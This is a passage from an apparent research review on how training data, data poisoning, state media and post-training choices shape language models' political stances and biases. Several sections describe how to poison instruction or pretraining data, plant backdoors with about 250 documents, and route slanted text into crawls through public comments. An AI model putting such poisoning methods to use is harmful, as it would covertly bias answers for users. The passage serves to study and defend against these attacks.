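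The openly instructed model (last column) also wrote the slanted training replies, and it turned negative on abortion only about a third of the time, so many of the "negative" abortion examples were probably not negative. Relative to that model's results, poisoning closed 92 per cent of the possible gap for abortion and 94 per cent for OpenAI, so the two topics barely differed in their resistance to poisoning.

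A second set of runs gives the researchers' explanation more support. When they trained the 7-billion-weight model with a small adapter instead of adjusting all its weights, negative answers rose from 1.5 to 33 per cent for Biden and from 3 to 61 per cent for OpenAI, but only from 12.5 to 16 per cent for abortion. Weaker training may have exposed a resistance that full training overcame. Equally, the model may have learned less from mixed examples than it would have from uniform ones. Training on the same number of uniformly hostile replies for each topic would separate the two explanations.

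A model's stance on a contested subject can still shift in at least one direction. Positive answers on abortion rose by 37.5 points, far more than for Biden or OpenAI, both of which the clean model already praised most of the time.

### Filtering and balancing the examples

The slant lowered the answers' quality scores, because a slanted reply answers a request that the user did not make, and the grader sees only the real request. GPT-4, scoring out of 10, gave the clean model's answers about Biden 7.3 and the poisoned model's 5.3. The score fell from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. Yet when Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found the bias hard to spot without looking things up.

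The same mismatch exists in the training examples, which makes a defence possible. The team had ChatGPT rate how well each reply in the dataset answered its request, then removed the low-scoring examples before training. Negative answers about Biden and OpenAI fell to roughly the clean model's level, though results varied by topic and some poisoned examples remained. The filter also kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples, so a developer who used it this way would discard over four fifths of the data, nearly all of it unpoisoned.

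Adding balanced examples on the same subject also worked. With 260 slanted examples about Biden in the data, 44.5 per cent of answers were negative. Adding 260 ordinary examples cut this to 21.5 per cent, and adding 520 cut it to 13 per cent. As expected from the gradient formula, balanced text about the target counteracted the implant. But the developer has to guess the target or cover every subject that somebody might want to slant.

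Trying to correct the model after training was less effective. Including a request to avoid bias in every question had almost no effect on Alpaca. In a poisoned GPT-3.5, it lowered the share of negative answers about Biden from 29 to 12 per cent, still far above the clean model's 0.5 per cent.

### Larger models and careless curation

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to sway. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tied the name "James Bond" to positive labels. Among models of 770 million to 11 billion weights, the larger ones mislabelled hostile texts about him more often. In the adapter runs on Alpaca, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33 per cent at 7 billion weights to 40.5 per cent at 65 billion.

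Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, testing 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples. Up to 2 per cent of these were hostile answers about Biden in the style of a Fox News presenter, and the rest were extracts from books. They scored the bias before and after fine-tuning and found that larger models generally picked up more of the slant, except in the Gemma 2 family. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also learned a marked bias, while OpenAI's moderation system blocked GPT-4o mini after the same training.

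For this test, Bowen and colleagues imagine a company that wants a balanced model for editing news but, through careless selection, trains it on articles that lean one way. Finding slanted examples in a dataset would therefore explain a stance shift but would not show that anyone intended it.

### What 250 documents can and cannot do

Pretraining data is easier to reach, because anybody can publish on the web, but a poisoner's text is diluted by trillions of other tokens (words or word fragments). In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted text could still affect a model. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on data that was 0.1 per cent planted text.

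One of the four tests used no trigger. The planted dialogues always favoured one product over a rival, or a false claim over a true one, for 50 pairs of each kind. After ordinary post-training, the poisoned models still preferred the planted side more often than clean models did. However, the models received only about 5 per cent of a full training run, and poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data takes a lot of text, a billion tokens in every trillion.

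A later result seemed to remove the second reservation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents, but not 100, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

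The behaviour was a burst of gibberish after a trigger string, which is very different from an opinion about a politician. Hardly any other text contains the trigger, so the remaining billions of tokens don't teach the model a different response to it. A politician appears in many documents, and each one influences the model's tone towards them. If the web holds 100,000 documents about the invented Senator Vale, 250 hostile ones are only a quarter of one per cent of the total. By contrast, the 52 slanted examples in Alpaca worked in instruction data where almost nothing else concerned Biden.

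Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. In a further experiment, they used a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

There is some direct evidence that a model's answers depend on how much of the text on a subject is false. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on nothing but statements about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France. The models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9 per cent of cases when 10 per cent of the statements were false, in 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and in more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were false.

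The experiment tested facts, and its percentages will not carry over to stances, which have no correct answer for a model to return to. It does suggest that a poisoner who supplies a tiny part of the text on a well-covered subject should expect little effect. However, well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones when the models saw both on the same schedule, which is some evidence against the idea that heavily discussed subjects resist change.

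### From a public comment to a training set

All these pretraining experiments placed the planted text directly in the training data. On the real web it first has to get there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for text posted as a public comment, by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(the page carries comments) × P(the comment stays in the extracted text) × P(the page passes the filters)
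= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent

The first number comes from a sample of 181,857 archived web pages, of which 3.4 per cent had comments. The second is the share of comments that remained after software reduced the page to plain text. The third covers the checks that developers run before training. About 29 per cent of the pages passed general rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40 per cent of those passed a test for English, and 47 per cent of those scored high enough on quality.

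So the chance that a randomly chosen page could carry a planted comment into the training set is a little over one in a thousand. Graf and colleagues consider this enough to worry about, because the web is enormous and 250 documents can plant a backdoor. But the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, so it doesn't establish how many documents it would take to plant an opinion.

The estimate is also rough. For ethical reasons, the team posted nothing on live sites and instead swapped planted text into stored copies of pages. Real sites may block automated posting, which testing on copies would not show. The calculation also uses one openly published set of filters, and those used by large companies may be stricter or looser.

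### What remained after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues then measured how planted text affects models trained on it. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text containing small amounts of material that favoured one brand over another (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the rise in this score over a clean model when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens.

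| Model size (weights) | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The effect on the pretrained models is clear and hardly depends on model size. Instruction tuning on clean data then removes most of it, especially in the larger models. At 1.3 billion weights, 2.6 of the 19 points remain.

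Even the remaining effect is doubtful. The tuned model's score rose by 3.3 points with a tenth as much planted text and by 2.3 points with a hundredth as much, so the effect no longer varied consistently with the amount of planted text. The test used only three brand pairs, with 20 comparisons for each, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

This weakens the case for pretraining poisoning as a way to plant a stance, because the public mostly uses models that have been through post-training. The conditions also favoured the poisoner. The model had 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 52 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data meant about 52 million tokens on a single commercial rivalry. Few ordinary web pages compare Citroën with Renault point by point, whereas poisoned text about a well-known politician or a war would compete with a large amount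 of other text. If that much repetition on a little-discussed subject has so little lasting effect, scattered comments about a famous person should have less.

However, Zhang, Rando and colleagues still found an effect after post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights, over five times the size of the largest that Graf and colleagues trained. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain why their results differ. Neither team tested a political stance, and both compared the probabilities of prepared sentences instead of reading what the models wrote when asked. We would learn more from an experiment with a political subject, a larger model and free-form answers than from another estimate of how comments spread.

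### Defences for web text

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. For pretraining, defences that act beforehand are appealing because removing a slant afterwards may mean retraining the model from scratch.

Current filters mostly treat an article and the comments below it as one text. Graf and colleagues propose separating them so that developers can drop the comments or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anybody can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast one user can post and removing repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues do not test any of these measures, and dropping all comments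 would also remove much of a model's exposure to ordinary people's arguments.

Developers can run checks during and after full-sized training runs, which outside researchers can seldom afford. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that companies plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, in several known amounts, and check which survive in the finished product. Companies could then measure what survives instead of extrapolating from small models. If a slant arose by accident, or an outsider planted it unnoticed, the remaining option is to test the finished model's answers, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed in 2021.

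Protection will probably be weakest outside English. If a language has little text on the web, the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of a model's training data in that language. Graf and colleagues single out developers of non-English models as especially exposed.

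## State media in training data

A government that controls its country's press can have many newspapers print the same text and stop them from printing the opposite. It faces far less competition than someone who plants a few hundred documents about a famous politician, about whom much else has been written. Developers collect the newspapers' articles when they gather training data from the open web.

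Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May) that state media control already affects commercial models, including American ones that the controlling government neither owns nor regulates. They study "state-coordinated media", which is news text that a government scripts or curates, whichever outlet prints it. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people use it as a political weapon. The process resembles data poisoning, but it works whether or not anyone intends to influence a model. The researchers write in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026) that they have no evidence that governments targeted language models in the past.

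### Adding praise and removing criticism

Suppose that, of 1,000 web pages about a minister in some language, 200 are favourable, 200 critical and 600 neutral. If the government has newspapers print 300 more favourable pages, favourable pages outnumber critical ones 500 to 200, or 2.5 to 1. If it also forces 150 of the critical pages offline, the ratio becomes 500 to 50, or 10 to 1. In this example, censorship shifts the ratio more than scripting does, although it involves half as many pages.

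A model trained on these pages learns that praise usually follows the minister's name. The scripted pages also repeat the same phrases, so their effects on the weights add up, as the effects of the hostile examples about Senator Vale did.

State outlets are also often free to read, while many independent publishers have put up paywalls, and some, such as the New York Times, have sued AI companies over the use of their work. A crawler, the software that collects web pages for training, can therefore reach the official version of events more easily.

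Waight and colleagues chose China for their case study because its web is huge, its government controls the media strictly, and researchers can trace some of the official text to its source. Members of the team had previously linked 530,694 newspaper articles to scripts from the central government. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

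### Official wording in an open corpus

The first of the six studies looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from a large web archive called Common Crawl. Its Chinese portion has about 189 million documents. The researchers compared documents by their five-word sequences:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times that sequence i occurs in each document. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. For two documents of equal length without repeated sequences, that means sharing a fifth of their sequences. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86 and 95 per cent of them involved copying, from each other or from a common source.

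About 3.1 million Chinese documents in this corpus, or 1.64 per cent, share wording with state-coordinated articles. Among documents that name particular leaders or political institutions, the rate ranges from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the subject. Among documents about football or the weather, it is close to the overall rate.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matches were partial, and many came from web pages that combined several unrelated texts. So official wording had spread well beyond official outlets, but a match doesn't mean the whole page was state news.

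Good Authority reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a corpus than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure counts state news copied anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia text on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers used the same method to search for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio was about 12, which is a fairer comparison and still a large difference.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

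A public corpus shows what developers could have used, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. The second study therefore tested whether their models had memorised state-coordinated text. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated text and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase at a temperature of zero and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was below 40 per cent of the length of the longer of the two.

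The GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, so completing even a few per cent is good evidence that the phrases were in that data.

A model's ability to reproduce a propaganda phrase is only limited evidence of where it saw the phrase. A typical phrase calls for strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses", a Party slogan that the model could also have seen quoted by a foreign reporter or mocked by a critic. The researchers therefore also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is harder to explain by stray quotations. These results don't show that the text changed the models' answers to political questions.

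### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested that directly, and it is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed a model's training data. They took Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining with an adapter on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- news articles from the state-controlled press that were not scripted, matched to the first set by topic, year and length
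- random web pages of similar length from CulturaX, without those that resembled state-coordinated text

Each version then received the same instruction tuning in English and answered in Chinese 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the base model's, which was Llama 2 with the same instruction tuning but no extra Chinese text. A score of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

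After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 6,400 documents, so this was their first measurement, and fewer articles might have had the same effect. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the base model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 random web pages. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news documents answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on the same number of scripted news documents also answered no and called China a democracy.

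### What the three sets can separate

The scripting itself seems to add to the shift. The scripted articles moved the model further than the random web pages did, so the shift isn't explained entirely by the most obvious alternative, that people who write in Chinese are more favourable to China whoever controls the press. The scripted articles also had a larger effect than unscripted articles on similar subjects, which suggests the shift isn't only due to the Party's respectful language, which any report of a Party congress may repeat.

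Neither comparison isolates the effect of state control as a whole. The unscripted articles also came from a controlled press, so the gap between the two kinds of news shows only what scripting adds to that control. The random pages came largely from a censored web and differed from the news in both subject and source. The experiment did not include Chinese-language reporting on the same events from a free press, such as Taiwan's. If a fourth copy of the model, trained on such articles, had shifted almost as far as the copy trained on scripted news, state control would explain little of the effect.

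The experiment probably also exaggerates how much 6,400 articles would matter in ordinary training. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese beforehand, and the articles came last, when new text tends to have the most influence. Good Authority gives this timing as a reason for caution. The timing may also explain why the effect survived instruction tuning. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, where planted text was mixed in throughout pretraining, instruction tuning removed most of the brand preference. The win rate of 80 per cent measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

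The scripted articles also shifted answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. Answers in Korean shifted less, and those in English shifted somewhat. This led to the prediction that commercial models, if they had learned from the same kind of text, would give answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

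### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each pair of answers so that a rater saw both in one language and could not tell which was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that reflected better on its subject. For 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time on average. For 191 questions on other subjects, they did so 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. This rules out the possibility that Chinese answers, or their translations, sound more favourable on every subject.

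With language models as judges and a larger set of questions, the share was 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the higher share. Several models were also more favourable in Chinese to the governments of Russia and North Korea, though not to those of Britain and the United States.

The fifth study used questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, with 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' wording. In a separate sample of political requests from WildChat, half were for help writing text such as school essays and work documents, and 30 per cent were for information or opinions. A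 slant in the answers could therefore end up in documents that carry the user's name.

These two studies confirm the prediction, but other causes could produce the same gap. Nobody can retrain GPT-4o on three sets of Chinese text, so studies of commercial models cannot rule out that Chinese writing would be more favourable even without state control. National pride would explain warm answers about China better than warm answers about North Korea.

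The language of a question is also evidence of who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that one clause about the asker's politics could change a model's survey answers considerably, and asking in Chinese may have a similar effect. Testers could check this by asking in Chinese and introducing themselves as critics of the Party. If the answers became as critical as the English ones, the model would be adjusting to its audience.

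### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries without a free press. The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. This rule excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, whose training text comes from many countries with different media laws. For each country, the researchers put about 134 questions on its leaders and institutions to four GPT and Claude models, in both English and the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

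The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. The researchers suggest that competing news outlets may produce more negative coverage.

This is a correlation across countries that differ in many ways besides press freedom. Turkmenistan, for example, is poorer than Denmark and has far less text online. The team ruled out some other explanations. When they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the pattern did not appear, so these languages don't produce warmer answers about governments in general. The results were much the same when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

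Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data fits all six best. They seem right about the direction of the effect. Its size in commercial models is less certain, because only the Llama experiment varied the training text, and its conditions were far from those of a commercial training run. So it is unclear how much of the 75.3 per cent is due to state media.

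The mechanism isn't limited to authoritarian states. In a smaller test on vaccination schedules, official public-health text also appeared to shape answers in a country's own language. Any institution could have the same effect if it publishes a lot of consistent text on a subject with little other coverage.

### The 2026 replication

The models in the paper were largely out of use by the time it appeared, so the same team's *Model Audit* (2026) repeated the phrase test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study on nine models that were then current. These included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and a panel of six language models served as judges. All nine tested models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

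The smallest gap has a misleading explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59 per cent of the time because its English answers were already strongly favourable. A comparison between languages cannot detect a slant that is the same in both. The team therefore also compared the models with one another in *Cross-Model Audit* (2026), using a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise contests. It gives each combination of model and language a strength s, such that

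P(i is judged more favourable than j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Under this formula, it would win about 40 of every 41 comparisons with an average model. Training text and the rules that China imposes on its developers may each contribute to this result, and the ranking can't separate them.

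The percentages are not directly comparable with those in the paper, because the replication left out any question that a model refused in either language. In the *Model Audit*, this removed 22.5 per cent of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the excluded questions were the most sensitive ones, the results may understate or overstate the gap. *Cross-National Audit* (2026) again found that models gave more favourable answers in the national language for countries where the press is less free. Refusal rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 33.6 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

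*Memorization Evidence* (2026) reports that newer and larger models complete more of the official phrases than older ones. Some of that rise may come from changes in the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. Scoring used the best match anywhere in the output, so longer output had more chances to match. The models also completed state-coordinated phrases more often than phrases from general web text. That comparison is safer because it was made within each model, using the same procedure for both kinds of phrase.

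The training experiment has not been updated to the same extent. The companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, still presents results from Llama 2, and the paper's supplement adds only Llama 3.1. The evidence that newer models behave similarly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why they do.

### What remains on the open web

China is one of many countries whose state media appears in training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two public training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They count public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but use a database called State Media Monitor to separate outlets whose editors are independent from those that a government controls.

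In the English corpus, controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. From 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, while controlled outlets lost far fewer pages. Li and colleagues attribute the independent outlets' decline to publishers blocking the crawlers that gather training data.

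The 93 per cent figure is a share of state media pages, a small and shrinking category. They made up 0.36 per cent of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. Multiplying the shares gives a rise from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of the corpus for controlled outlets, and a fall from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent for independent ones. The main change was the near disappearance of independent public broadcasters, rather than the small growth in government text. The count excludes private newspapers, so it is weak evidence about the balance of English news as a whole.

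The labels also affect the trend. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent. The controlled group also doesn't represent a single point of view, since it includes outlets as different as Russia's RT, Qatar's Al Jazeera and Singapore's state media.

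State media take up a much larger part of the web in some smaller languages:

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

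Some outlets have no label, so the rest of the Uyghur pages may not be independent. Outlets labelled as controlled supply about a tenth of all Uyghur text in the corpus (17.8 per cent × 58.5 per cent), compared with about 0.18 per cent of English pages in 2025. In Nynorsk and Māori, a large share of state media comes from independent broadcasters, so the first column alone does not measure government slant.

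The Chinese figure of 0.2 per cent is well below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found, but the two teams used different corpora and counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas most of the matches that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX were on other sites that had copied official wording. Counting by site will miss most of these copies. Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model looks up their articles while answering, which is a separate way for the articles to affect its answers, but they did not train a model on them.

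### One developer's filter

A developer can respond by removing state text before training. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open-weight model with 30 billion weights that covers 34 European languages. Tilde first used blacklists to exclude sites of the kind that European authorities have banned for spreading propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. Tilde then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. It deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

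The objection is that such filtering is itself a political choice. Word clusters can identify a document's topic but not its position. A Russian exile's article against the invasion of Ukraine uses many of the same words as a column defending it, so the filter probably removed both. It would also have removed Russian-language writing in support of gay rights. As Bergmanis and colleagues describe it, the topic filter applied only to Russian, so the model would learn about the war mainly from text in other languages. The five benchmarks they used to test the base model cover grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, so they could not show whether its stance on the war had shifted.

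Leaving the text in is also a choice, because it lets the governments that publish most decide what the model reads. The objection is therefore not an argument against filtering itself. It is stronger against deleting whole subjects than against blocking particular publishers for their conduct, although a blacklist based on official bans lets another government make part of the decision. Tilde at least disclosed its rules, so people who disagree with them can see what was excluded.

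Blacklists also miss a lot. If Russian official wording spreads as Chinese wording does, most copies will be on sites that no list includes. Comparing documents with known scripts, as Waight and colleagues did, would find more of these copies without flagging independent writing on the same subjects, but it requires a collection of the scripts. No filter can restore criticism that censors kept off the web. A developer who wants it in the training data has to get it from independent publishers, many of whom now block crawlers.

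## Leanings from ordinary training data and developers' choices

A model can acquire a political lean without data poisoning or censorship. People who write a lot on the web hold a different mix of views from the general population, and developers' choices in post-training can add another lean.

### Political text in open training sets

A few developers publish their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examined the data behind three open models. The study used between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" covering both apolitical and centrist text.

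| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | Example conversations, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO mix | Preferences, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

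Well over 90 per cent of the text in every dataset has no political leaning. The post-training sets contain less political text than the pretraining sets, but that text is more one-sided.

The classifier's labels are imperfect. On human-labelled news articles, it found 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Neutral documents mislabelled as political could also distort the ratios in either direction. When about 95 per cent of documents are neutral, mislabelling 2 per cent of them would produce over a third of all the documents counted as political. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, without using the classifier. Left-leaning outlets supplied more articles in all three pretraining sets that they could check this way, which supports the classifier's result.

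They then compared the stances in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For the data, the score on each issue was

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 72 combinations of wording and instructions for each statement and 30 answers to each combination.

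The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and its main pretraining set, and 0.96 after training on example conversations. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its correlation of 0.66 could be due to chance.

These correlations are weaker evidence of cause than their size suggests. The four pretraining sets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's stances would probably match Pythia's data about as well as Falcon's own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they showed an association, not that changing the data would change the model. Feng and colleagues provide better evidence of a causal effect because they produced shifts with partisan forum text, though most were small.

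### Before and after post-training

The OLMo 3 base model leaned the same way as its finished versions, but more weakly, which suggests that pretraining set the direction. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about attitudes to countries. The study compared seven base models with the chat versions their developers made from them. Each model read about a clash between two countries, such as the downing of a military aircraft that had crossed a border, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing a country, so zero means no preference.

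Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was the only chat model that clearly favoured China. Its score for China rose from −0.15, indistinguishable from zero, to 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western chat models shifted against China relative to their base models, and three of the four Chinese ones shifted in its favour. Six of the seven therefore moved in the direction of their developer's country or region, but seven coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

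The paper's title claims too much. A base model follows instructions poorly, so it may have a lean that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out, as Bladon and Bent concede. Post-training could then partly reveal a preference that pretraining had created. The experiment by Waight and colleagues also shows that pretraining text can shift answers about China even when every version receives the same instruction tuning. The comparison does show that Alibaba's post-training greatly changed how Qwen answers these questions, but not whether example answers, human raters or an explicit rule caused the change.

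### Reward models

Post-training often uses a reward model, a separate model that scores candidate answers so that training can favour high-scoring ones. If the scores favour one political side, training can shift the chatbot towards that side, even if nobody wrote a political rule.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for such a lean in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic, in similar style and length. Three public reward models trained on human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The largest model leaned furthest left, though the three also differed in training data and method.

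Human preferences may reflect the politics of the raters, so the team also trained reward models to tell true statements from false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to elicit false answers, and obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each dataset, and eleven of the twelve combinations of size and dataset leaned left.

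The lean varied by topic. The table gives the score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, so a negative number means the left-leaning statements scored higher. Each figure is the overall lean in the team's regression plus its adjustment for that topic. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
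|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Fulay and colleagues found little political content in the truthfulness data (about 2 per cent of one dataset and under 1 per cent of the others) and removed it before training, so it probably doesn't explain the lean. They also tested whether style could explain it. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more negations, for instance, a reward model could learn to penalise the word "not". A crude model that uses only short word sequences reproduced the lean for the machine-written facts but not for the other three datasets.

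On climate change, a reward model trained on truthfulness may score right-leaning statements lower because of their factual errors, not their politics. Factual errors don't explain the result for labour unions, the topic in the table on which the truthfulness-trained models leaned furthest left, because that dispute is largely about values.

A more likely source is pretraining. Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may already have learned which issues are politically charged. Their Pythia models were also pretrained on the Pile, where Ceron and colleagues counted 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements in a more factual tone. Statements written by actual partisans would help to test this. The team did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the lean would appear in its answers.

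### Nineteen models on the same politicians

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared finished models from several regions. In late 2024, the researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, using the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name. In a new conversation, the same model read its description and rated, on a five-point scale, what the writer seemed to think of the person. The researchers tagged each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings by tag. They did not treat any model as the neutral baseline.

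The largest difference, between progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and those of two Arabic-oriented models, Jais and Silma, were the furthest towards the conservative nationalist end. Answers in Chinese were relatively favourable to people with pro-China positions and harsh on China's critics, which is consistent with the gap between Chinese and English that Waight and colleagues found.

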